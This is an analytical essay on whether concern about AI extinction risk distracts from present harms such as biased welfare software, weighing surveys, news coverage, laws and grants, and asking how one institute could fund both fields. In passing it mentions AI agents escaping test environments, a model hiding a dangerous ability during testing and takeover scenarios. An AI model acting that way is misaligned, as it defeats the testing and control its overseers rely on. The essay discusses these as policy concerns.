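Attention to existential risk could crowd present harms out of public concern, media coverage, lawmaking or funding, and could do so in one of these areas but not the others. Crowding out has occurred in an area if present harms get less than they would have if people had talked less about extinction. Showing that existential risk gets more than it used to, or more than it deserves, isn't enough.

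Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, split the argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects, which the table lists with their objections. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms.

| Alleged effect | Objection |
|---|---|
| It increases hype and investment. | ChatGPT more plausibly caused both the investment and the worry. |
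| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation. | Their power and money explain this better. Tobacco and energy executives usually played risks down. |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks. | Companies also react to present harms that hurt their brands, as Google did in 2024 when it withdrew an image generator. |
| Politicians write laws about future AI. | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. |

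Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about present harms may prioritise removing bias from training data, while someone worried about an AI takeover may consider that work useless. Overall, they find the distraction claim largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

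Their reconstruction makes the argument easier to defeat than it should be. It requires all four effects to occur, although any one of them might be enough to distract people. None of the four involves research budgets, which matter a great deal to Riedl. Politicians still pass laws on deepfakes, but that doesn't show they pass as many as they otherwise would.

Swoboda and colleagues rely mostly on Erich Grunewald for evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2023 he looked at new policies, internet searches, Twitter followers, grants and parallels with environmentalism. Grunewald works on AI governance and describes himself as closer to the side that worries about existential risk.

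### Public concern

The best evidence concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing uniform.

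Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, or how great its impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P value |
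|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
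| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of destroying humanity and mostly did not change opinions of present harms. In February they also made AI seem more capable of causing present harms, which is the opposite of distraction. Only the May result on impact supports the distraction claim, and its P value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger June experiment did not clearly reproduce either result. Its coefficients and P values imply that the headlines probably did not lower any of the three ratings of present harms by more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

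However, participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the public hears about AI for years. The ratings also didn't require a trade-off, since anyone could give both dangers nine out of ten. Distraction might appear only when people have to choose, such as between two petitions or two candidates. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks or sign a petition, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings.

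*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

A much smaller survey suggests that concern about one danger might even increase support for action on the other. For a project in an AI safety course, its author asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias in varying order. Those asked about safety first were more supportive of policy against bias (an effect of 0.23) and no less concerned about bias on any measure. Concern about safety was also positively correlated with concern about bias (0.28).

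This is weak evidence. With 82 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.47. The author measured three attitudes in each direction, and only one of the six comparisons was significant. If the comparisons were independent and the order of the questions made no difference, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one significant result.

By the time of the September 2026 polls, the public had been exposed to far more alarm about AI than any experiment could produce. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but they were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports continuing worry about jobs. In an Associated Press poll cited in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could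 End Humanity*, the share of Democrats who were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental effects rose from about half in 2025 to two-thirds.

Fear of extinction does not seem to have replaced other fears in this evidence, though nobody can observe how concerned people would have been without the warnings about extinction. People can also be concerned about AI without considering it a priority. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that only about half a percent of people in Gallup polls name AI or advancing technology as the most important issue. At that level, worries about AI compete for attention much more with other political issues than with each other.

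### News coverage and the Coxon case

Until recently, talk of extinction did not seem to hold the public's attention well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that such talk had not produced sustained mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Ten months later, Jacob Coxon's post about his resignation from Anthropic drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

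Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the attention given to the summer's hacks by AI agents. They recall a few headlines, orders of magnitude fewer than Coxon's predictions later drew, and they blame a "warped media environment" that favours existential risk over better-grounded concerns. They think the hacks drew little interest because hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people. Coxon's warning was visceral, and many people in AI safety were already eager to talk to reporters. The public also learned that executives who thought AI might kill everyone were racing to build it anyway.

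This is good evidence that attention was unequal, but poor evidence of displacement. The hacks took place in July and Coxon resigned in September, so his story can't have pushed the early reports of the hacks off the front page. A dramatic prediction can get more attention than an actual incident, but here both support the concerns of people in AI safety. The contrast therefore isn't evidence of how many stories on wrongful arrests or welfare software newspapers would otherwise have printed.

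Coxon's resignation may have revived interest in the hacks. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes him as drawing attention to a series of developments that hadn't captured the world's attention on their own. Mint's report on his departure mentions the recent incidents in which AI models broke out of test environments. So does The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report on public opinion that month.

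A better test would be to count stories about present harms before and after 8 September and compare the counts with those from the same weeks in other years. Small newspapers are the most likely to lose such stories, because the reporter who would have investigated a hospital's biased software may spend the month interviewing people about extinction.

Grunewald's search data come a little closer to such a test. In spring 2023 a letter called for a pause, Hinton left Google and hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction. Grunewald compared Google searches before and after these events for 14 topics, mostly AI ethics researchers, their organisations and the harms they study. Search interest rose for 11 and fell for three.

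Interest in AI in general was also growing, so Grunewald used a statistical model to separate its effect from that of interest in existential risk. For ten topics, he could not distinguish the effect of interest in existential risk from zero. The effect was positive for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and negative for copyright and "AI ethics". He names copyright as a possible exception to his conclusion that there was no distraction, but his figures also suggest distraction, more weakly, for "AI ethics". He acknowledges that the model leaves out other possible causes.

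AI ethics advocates also gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring, with sudden jumps for Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic. But many new followers may have come for their criticism of existential risk rather than their work on present harms. An auditor of welfare software who becomes famous for arguing about extinction on television may bring little attention to welfare software.

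The claim that existential risk displaces present harms in media coverage therefore remains unproven. The 2023 data are evidence against a large effect at that time, but existential risk received much more attention in September 2026, so the 2023 results may not apply.

### Laws and summits

Grunewald's main evidence on policy was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It came five months after the statement on extinction, yet it covered bias, fraud, privacy and job loss. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". That month she had also warned that talk of hypothetical harms shifts resources and legislative attention away from present ones. In 2023 members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy.

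President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it still shows that officials could attend to both kinds of risk shortly after a wave of alarm. An introduced bill is weaker evidence, since it requires little of its sponsor and most bills never become law.

Newsom's veto is also weaker evidence against the distraction claim than it seems. Swoboda and colleagues cite it to show that politicians don't put future risks first, and it does show that one politician didn't. But one of his reasons was that the bill concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous. That is close to the distraction claim itself, since he thought a law could focus on some risks and miss others.

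The AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023 is a clearer case of crowding out. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Grunewald counts this as some evidence that existential risk distracts from present harms. The organisers had said in advance that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms, but this division of labour is sensible only if those institutions do handle them.

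A summit has a fixed number of roundtables, so giving one to a subject means taking it from another. Laws are more flexible, since a legislature can add a chapter on bias to a bill about dangerous models, but legislators and their staff have limited time. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers from immediate security risks. The Lords also accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

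Alarm about existential risk may have helped with present harms in the case of the European Union's AI Act. The pause letter prompted members of the European Parliament to write a letter of their own, even though they doubted its warnings about existential risk. The paper reporting the survey of 82 people suggests that the members' letter may have sped up the Act. But Joanna Bryson, whom Sætra and Danaher quote, suspected that the later extinction statement was an attempt to slow or misdirect the Act. There is little evidence for either effect.

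Even a legislature with unlimited time might have to choose between measures, because a law meant to reduce one kind of risk can make another worse. Some people who worry about existential risk have wanted only a few companies to develop the most powerful models, because fewer rivals would mean less of a race. People worried about present harms might object that so few companies could mean less choice, less scrutiny and more concentrated power. Antitrust rules might reduce that harm.

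### Funding

A null result on public concern is weak evidence about budgets, because foundations don't divide their money according to opinion polls. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that attention to existential risk doesn't distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

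Grunewald looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large supporters of AI ethics. Dividing each grant's amount by its duration gives a rough comparison.

| Funder and recipient | Grant made in 2021, per year | Grant made in 2023, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford to DAIR | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

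All three recipients got more money per year. Ford made its 2023 grants in August, after the alarm that spring, but MacArthur may have made its grants before it. In 2021 MacArthur had also given DAIR $1 million over two years, and Grunewald's list contains no renewal. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms, but they didn't say over how many years.

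These grants make a sudden collapse in funding unlikely. But they went to some of the best-known groups in AI ethics, which foundations would probably cut last. A small organisation that helps tenants challenge automated decisions could lose its only grant, and the loss would not appear in such a list.

More recent totals are difficult to compare. Coefficient Giving's $205 million for technical AI safety since January 2024 is the total of one funder's grants, while the ten philanthropies' pledge of a similar amount has no timetable. Even exact totals would not show whether attention to existential risk crowds out work on present harms. If foundations spend $10 million a year on present harms and a new donor adds $50 million for existential risk, the share for present harms falls from 100% to 17%, but the amount stays the same.

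Whether AI safety funding displaces work on present harms depends largely on what the donors would have funded otherwise. Donors in effective altruism might have chosen global health or animal welfare over audits of hiring software, so much of their AI safety money would probably not have gone to AI ethics. Displacement is more plausible at general technology foundations and universities, where one committee may choose between a project on deception in AI models and one on racial bias.

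Funding for AI safety can also draw researchers away from present harms. If a computer scientist who would have studied bias takes a better-paid job in AI safety, the field of bias research has one fewer researcher, even though its budget is unchanged. But a student who enters AI because of worries about extinction may end up working on fairness. Counting how many researchers move in each direction would show more about these effects than adding up grants.

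Grunewald also considers environmentalism, which has a longer history, but finds no clear answer there. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and gets less attention at international meetings than climate change. Santosh Harish, an expert he cites, doesn't think climate change was a distraction, because rich countries had begun to control air pollution before they turned to climate change, and poor countries never forgot about air pollution. But Grunewald notes that concern about the climate could have slowed the decline of pollution in rich countries without stopping it.

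### The reverse charge

Some people in AI safety make the opposite complaint, that a preoccupation with present harms delays preparation for catastrophe. The philosopher Huw Price comes close to this view in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), where he criticises a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention.

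Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real rate at around one in 100. For AI, Price suggests that even commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights is only a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. By that standard, he argues, dismissing leading scientists' warnings is "little short of reckless".

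Price makes a good case against dismissing existential risk, but he doesn't show that work on present harms has delayed any preparation for it. An editorial that tells governments to ignore a danger could delay preparation, but an auditor who studies welfare software without commenting on that danger may not delay it at all. Likewise, someone who calls biased software trivial does more to crowd out work on it than a colleague who studies AI takeover and never mentions bias.

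There is even less evidence for the reverse charge, that attention to present harms crowds out work on existential risk. In the survey of 82 people, those who first thought about bias were no less concerned about safety. The reaction to Coxon shows that existential risk can dominate the news despite the attention to present harms. Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophe, which fits the charge better, but he also worried about burdening California's companies and hindering innovation, and those would have been reasons for a veto even without the deepfake bills.

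Governments' record on pandemics suggests that preparation for catastrophes can fail even without competition from work on present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject most warnings about existential risk from AI, agree that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes. A 2019 report put the cost of adequate pandemic preparation at $1–2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since 2009, but governments never carried out most of them. One reason is that voters reward relief more than prevention, which would still be true if all work on biased software ended.

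Price, like Sætra and Danaher, wants institutions to manage both kinds of risk together. Sætra and Danaher compare the task to running a chemical company, which must prevent spills this year and plan for a future in which its whole business may be obsolete. The comparison is useful, but a company's executives can settle disputes about its budget, while nobody has that authority over AI safety and AI ethics.

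Grunewald came to think that people should argue about the size of the risks instead, because agreeing on that would end the dispute over distraction. This is only partly true. Someone who considers extinction a fantasy will regard any money spent on preventing it as wasted, and someone who puts the chance at 10% may accept a large sacrifice to prevent it. But people who take both kinds of harm seriously still need to know how much an extra roundtable or grant for one will take away from work on the other.

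## Should one organisation cover both without agreed priorities?

Nobody has the authority to divide money between the fields of AI safety and AI ethics, but the director of a single organisation divides its budget every year. Suppose Ruth, who audits welfare software, and Anders, who studies deception in AI systems, both apply to an institute that can pay ten researchers. The director could hire only people like Ruth, only people like Anders, or some of each without deciding whose work matters more. Most arguments for hiring some of each are good reasons for Ruth and Anders to learn from each other, but they do little to help the director decide how many of each to hire.

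### Shared causes and conflicting remedies

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that researchers on each side have practical reasons to take the other's work seriously. The policies, research directions and collaborations chosen for today's problems could affect how advanced AI turns out. People working on today's problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. Ruth, for example, might want to know which decisions agencies will hand to software in five years, before they sign the contracts.

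Some present and catastrophic harms have the same technical cause. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because their training data contained both. One team could filter out both. Other shared causes are commercial. Bristow and colleagues find that both communities worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and think technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously. In a more political version of the argument, nearly all the harm comes from the unchecked power of a few AI companies. On this view, Ruth and Anders can disagree about how capable AI will become and still both want to restrain the companies.

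But people who agree about a cause can still want conflicting remedies. Suppose a government proposes to license anyone who trains a very powerful model, and the safety checks cost so much that only four companies can afford them. Anders may welcome the licence because fewer companies would be racing, while Ruth may fear that it would reduce competition and outside scrutiny. The institute has to send the government one answer. Agreeing that the companies' power is to blame doesn't settle what that answer should be, since the licence would both restrain the four companies and protect them from competitors.

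A specialised institute would face this argument too. Bristow and colleagues list open models and the power of AI companies among many questions that don't divide people neatly into two camps. Nora Belrose's support for open models is one example within AI safety. Shared causes are therefore a good reason for joint work on particular remedies, such as cleaning up training data, once someone has checked that the remedy helps both groups.

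### Small harms that add up

The director would have an easier choice if Ruth and Anders were working on the same problem. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) suggests one way they might be. A decisive risk is the possibility of a sudden, enormous event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

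Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with an imagined 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they expect AI systems to be watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, and already unstable financial markets collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

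In this scenario each problem makes the next one worse. A society with stable markets, secure infrastructure and trusted institutions might have recovered from the blackout. Work on surveillance, disinformation or job loss could therefore also be work on existential risk, even if nobody doing it expects AI to take over.

The scenario shows that such a collapse is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think it less plausible than a sudden takeover and leaves the modelling to future research. She answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that the modern world is much more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But most economies recovered from the pandemic, so it is better evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide than that it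 can become permanent.

Even a director who fully accepted the theory might not give Ruth's work equal weight. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications, and her scenario relies on those that could damage whole systems. Software that wrongly stops 5,000 disabled people's benefits does serious harm but probably brings civilisation no closer to collapse. If the institute valued Ruth's audits only for preventing a collapse, it would have adopted Anders's goal with a longer list of causes. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, from the University of Cambridge, describes a connection that suits Ruth better, because the present harm is itself what might become permanent. Biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together entrench discrimination and lock in extreme inequality.

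Decisive and accumulative risks also need different safeguards. Kasirzadeh says superintelligence needs controls like those on nuclear weapons, including international monitoring, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risk, she wants many bodies to watch different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. She proposes combining the two approaches, but a government that did so would still have to decide how many inspectors to assign to each kind of risk.

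### A definition that covers all harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define "AI safety" broadly, as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias, loss of privacy and economic harm as well as catastrophe. They reject limiting the field to catastrophic harm from future systems, because most technical work in AI safety involves experiments on existing models. They also reject classifying it as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude philosophical work on questions such as whether intelligent systems would seek power.

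Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect their definition to reduce harm in practice. Two research teams might run similar experiments on a current model, but if people in the field care only about catastrophe, the team that promises lessons for future systems will more easily get attention and money. A company could also talk about distant catastrophes to look responsible while resisting rules for the products it sells today. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they want funders to accept projects that don't mention catastrophe. They also think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

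A shared definition doesn't settle how to divide the money. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose to rank projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. They accept that work on catastrophe would lose its automatic priority, but say it would still come first if it prevented the most harm. They suspect it wouldn't, but this is what Ruth and Anders disagree about. To compare their projects, the director would need an estimate of the chance of a takeover and a view on how much future generations count. Since a ranking by merit is a set of priorities, the proposal is an argument for covering both subjects with agreed priorities.

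The definition would also exclude part of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some research concerns legitimate power, justice for people AI has already harmed, or transparency for its own sake, and that much of this research doesn't aim to reduce harm. A woman whose loan application is rejected may deserve an explanation even if it prevents no future mistakes. An institute that followed this definition strictly might fund Ruth's audits but not a colleague who helps claimants understand past decisions.

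### When should an institute hedge?

A director who can't tell whether Ruth or Anders is right has a reason to hire both if extra researchers on the same problem achieve less and less. Uncertainty alone is not a reason to split the staff if the institute only wants to prevent as much harm as possible on average. Savers buy shares in several companies because they fear losing everything, and an institute with that aim doesn't share their motive.

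Suppose five researchers achieve 70% of what ten would achieve on the same problem, and ten deception researchers would prevent 100 units of harm. The table shows how much harm the institute would prevent under three hiring plans, depending on how much ten auditors would prevent.

| Value of ten auditors | Ten deception researchers | Five of each | Ten auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 91 | 30 |
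| 60 | 100 | 112 | 60 |
| 200 | 100 | 210 | 200 |
| 300 | 100 | 280 | 300 |

Hiring five of each is the best of the three options if the auditors' work is worth between about 43 and 233 units. The director therefore doesn't need an exact ranking, but she needs to know that neither kind of work is much more valuable than the other.

People who put existential risk first often think it *is* vastly more valuable to work on, because so many lives are at stake. With about eight billion people alive today, ten researchers who lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives on average, without counting future generations. Ten auditors who instead stopped software from wrongly cutting off 50,000 people's benefits would do more good only if six or fewer such mistakes were as bad as one death. Counting future generations could make the difference thousands of times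 larger, far outside the range in which an even split is best.

This argument depends on how much the researchers reduce the risk, and nobody knows how to measure a change of one in a million. If they reduced it by only one in a billion, they would save eight lives on average, and the auditors would do more good unless it took more than 6,000 mistakes to equal one death. The size of a danger is a much stronger reason to favour a project with a believable way of reducing it than to favour the whole subject. Counting future generations makes the uncertainty harder to deal with, because even a tiny effect could then outweigh the audits.

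A mixed staff can also respond to new evidence faster. If an AI system began to deceive its operators in a new way, an institute of ten auditors might need a year to find people who understood the problem. But this matters less if other organisations already employ such people. An institute of ten is a small part of the field and doesn't have to hedge against every possibility itself.

### Agreement without a shared reason

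The table also shows how colleagues could agree on a budget while keeping opposite priorities. Suppose Ruth values ten auditors at 200 and Anders values them at 50. Ruth would rather have five auditors and five deception researchers, which she values at 210, than ten auditors. Anders would rather have the same mixture, which he values at 105, than ten deception researchers.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends incompletely theorised agreements like this one for AI policy. It takes the idea from constitutional law and cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement made possible by such agreement. The paper's conditions and warnings suggest the following steps.

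1. The participants ask whether they can resolve their disagreement soon. If an experiment next month could settle it, they should probably wait.
2. They ask whether they face a shared practical problem that is too urgent to leave until they agree.
3. If the disagreement looks intractable and the problem is urgent, they set the disagreement aside and look for a measure that each of them has a reason to support.
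4. They describe the measure precisely enough for someone to carry it out. A certification scheme with named tests would qualify, but a promise to develop AI responsibly would not.
5. They continue the deeper argument separately, because the agreement is a stopgap.

Stix and Maas suggest several subjects for such agreements, including military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that others could misuse. They also suggest limits on opaque systems that influence what people see and do. Someone concerned with present harms may object to the manipulation itself, while someone concerned with the distant future may fear that one generation will use these systems to impose its values on all later ones.

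The proposal was intended to help the communities cooperate while remaining separate. People in one organisation have to agree on a budget as well as a few policies, and they need a way to choose which part of a policy to defend when they can't get all of it.

### Which AI incidents should companies report?

Suppose the institute hires five people like Ruth and five like Anders, and together they campaign for a law that makes companies report AI incidents. Ruth wants the reports because a person who loses her benefits sees only her own case, while a regulator could notice that the same software has made thousands of similar mistakes. Anders wants to know when a system deceives its testers or escapes its limits, even if nobody gets hurt, because near misses may be signs of something worse to come. Their colleague Miriam thinks companies owe the public an account of what their products do,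 whether or not it prevents harm.

All three support the sentence "Companies must report serious AI incidents to a regulator", but they still have to define "serious". The table compares three possible definitions.

| Event | Death, injury or over $1 million in damage | Wrong decision about a person | System evades its operators' controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software wrongly stops 5,000 people's benefits, costing each of them $900 | Only if the law adds the losses together | Yes | No |
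| Hospital software wrongly gives a patient low priority, and he dies | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model hides a dangerous ability during testing, but its developers notice | No | No | Yes |
| An AI agent escapes from a test and does $2 million of damage to another company | Yes | No | Yes |

They could include all three definitions, but the regulator might then get more reports than it can handle, and the order in which it investigated them would amount to a ranking even if the law contained none. Suppose companies and agencies report 30,000 wrong decisions and 200 cases of evasion a year, and the regulator can investigate 1,000 reports. If it picks reports at random, only about seven will be cases of evasion. If it investigates all 200 of those first, it will have time for fewer than 3% of the wrong decisions.

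Ruth and Anders can avoid much of this conflict by explaining why they want the reports. Ruth mainly needs patterns, so agencies could publish quarterly error rates for different groups of people. Anders needs details of unusual events, so companies could report each case of evasion separately. The regulator would receive far fewer individual reports, and both would get most of what they want. Colleagues can therefore agree on the text of a law without resolving their disagreement, and still benefit from discussing it.

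They may find it harder to agree on who should see the reports. Ruth wants them to be public so that claimants can appeal. Anders may want to keep some secret, because companies might otherwise hide near misses and attackers might learn how to get around safeguards. The regulator could publish the error rates at once and delay the technical details until companies have fixed the fault.

Better drafting won't help if a minister offers to pass the rules on evasion but drop the rules on welfare software. Anders may think half a law is better than none. Ruth may feel that her work helped win a law that does nothing for the people she wanted to protect. The institute could have agreed in advance to accept either half on its own, or to insist on both. Either policy would treat Ruth and Anders alike without ranking their concerns. But accepting either half lets politicians choose which group benefits,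 and insisting on both may leave the institute with nothing.

Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can be brittle, because people who skip discussing their underlying disagreement may not know where their agreement ends. The minister's offer reveals such a gap. Early agreement can also prevent a discussion that would have led everyone to a better measure. People may sign something so vague that it hides their differences and changes nothing. Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent, which others may dispute. Ruth, with her short timeline, may want a reporting law this year, while Anders may prefer to spend two more years on the definition of evasion.

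An agreement is more likely to last if it imposes specific duties, gives each side something it would not want to lose, and states in advance what neither side may trade away. A review date also helps, because people's reasons may stop supporting the same policy. If Anders came to expect a takeover within three years, he might want the regulator to move all its staff to work on evasion, and the original agreement would give Ruth little protection.

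### Objections to the mixed institute

An institute that works on everything from welfare software to human extinction may struggle to explain its purpose to donors and applicants. It can address this by defining itself by the kind of work it does. If a team of auditors tests one system for racial bias and another for deception, donors and applicants will understand why they work together. This explanation is less convincing for a think tank that publishes on whatever interests its staff.

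More seriously, the institute may have no standard for dropping a project. If nobody is allowed to compare Ruth's work with Anders's, weak projects can survive because cancelling them would look like taking sides. A fixed budget for each team partly solves this, since Ruth's team can compare its audits with each other and stop the least useful one.

To compare projects across teams, Sætra and Danaher suggest a risk matrix, which charts each risk by likelihood and impact. They tentatively rate the destruction of humanity by an AI system that escapes control as unlikely but very high in impact, and bias as extremely likely but lower in impact. Managers can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or end the activity that causes it. The chart makes disagreements easier to see but doesn't resolve them. Anders, for example, would probably rate loss of control as more likely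 than Sætra and Danaher do. They also acknowledge that some people consider the supposedly objective scoring of risks a political act.

A simpler option for the director is to drop projects that another organisation would do equally well, which requires no view about which risk is worse. But suppose a donor leaves and the institute can pay only six people. Cutting both teams to three would seem fair but might leave each too small to finish anything. If the director keeps one team intact, she has to decide which. A mixed institute can manage without an agreed ranking while its income is steady, but it needs an agreed rule for what to cut when money runs short.

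The two teams may also work in parallel and learn nothing from each other, much like the compartmentalised coexistence that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in research papers. That would remove much of the reason for having one institute, though it isn't necessarily a failure, because specialists often work best with other specialists and the teams can still share administrative staff. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would integrate the work, so that people who study toxic language follow research on the mechanisms inside models and people who study deception learn from research on misinformation. A smaller first step would be for each team to check the other's proposed safeguards for side effects, such as the bias that filters for toxic language can introduce. If neither team had changed a plan because of the other after two years, the director would have good evidence that combining them wasn't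 working.

Some people will suspect that the institute uses one concern as cover for the other. Sætra and Danaher quote Emily Bender's remark that people who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Ruth may wonder whether the director hired her to make a campaign about extinction look more respectable, and Anders may wonder whether colleagues call ordinary audits safety research to attract donors who fear an AI takeover. The institute can reduce these suspicions by publishing what each team spends, guaranteeing both budgets for several years and letting either team disagree with the director in public. The director's motives would then matter less, because a good audit helps claimants even if she paid for it partly to improve the institute's image.

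These protections won't persuade everyone. Sætra and Danaher note that some critics connect the focus on existential risk with eugenics, and doubt that such critics would want to agree on a risk matrix. The institute could still do useful work on present harms without these critics, but it should not claim to speak for AI ethics as a whole.

### How existing organisations combine the two

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both concerns in its name. It became a non-profit organisation in November 2024 and held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris in February 2025. It has more than 2,000 members, according to CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian alliance. Its mission is to ensure that AI systems operate safely and ethically for the benefit of all humanity, according to *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* by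 Purdue University, a partner organisation. The mission statement doesn't rank safety and ethics.

According to CDAC Network, the association divides its work by method. One part develops the technical foundations of "provably safe and ethical AI", and the other campaigns for enforceable rules that go beyond company self-regulation. Its purpose therefore doesn't depend on ranking risks. However, the technical goal may suit some concerns better than others. An engineer might prove that a system will stay within certain limits, but nobody can prove that it is fair without first choosing a definition of fairness. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that scholars even dispute whether fairness in AI can be measured. A programme built around proof could therefore come to favour AI safety without anyone deciding that it should.

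Some of the association's money comes from the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the 2023 pause letter. The institute announced a $1.85 million grant in *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) and a $1.95 million grant in a 2026 notice with the same title. Both grants are for general support, so they don't set how much the association must spend on each concern. But the source of the money may not reassure people who already suspect that AI safety uses AI ethics as cover.

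IASEAI also avoids some of the choices that Ruth and Anders's director would face, because its members and affiliates can have their own jobs, budgets and specialities. For example, the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is an affiliate but keeps its own name and mission. The association still has to choose speakers and policies, but it can include both communities without paying all their salaries.

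The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at the University of Cambridge, is named after its main subject. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was its executive director when he and Stephen Cave argued that people should stop treating near-term and long-term concerns as separate. Matthijs Maas worked there when he and Charlotte Stix proposed incompletely theorised agreements. Their work is evidence that a centre for existential risk can take present harms seriously, but that isn't the same as giving them equal priority. The centre has more reason to study present harms that could contribute to a catastrophe than those that couldn't. Its purpose is clearer than that of an institute with no stated priorities, though someone like Ruth might feel like a guest if she worked there.

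The Future of Life Institute combines the concerns differently, through separate campaigns and grants. Stix and Maas mention that it took part in years of joint work on military AI by people with both near-term and long-term concerns. By contrast, its pause letter warned of powerful "digital minds" that their creators could not reliably control. The letter did not formally rank risks, but Bristow and colleagues report that critics thought it neglected existing harms. The institute also funds IASEAI, so it can support cooperation between the two communities without employing members of both.

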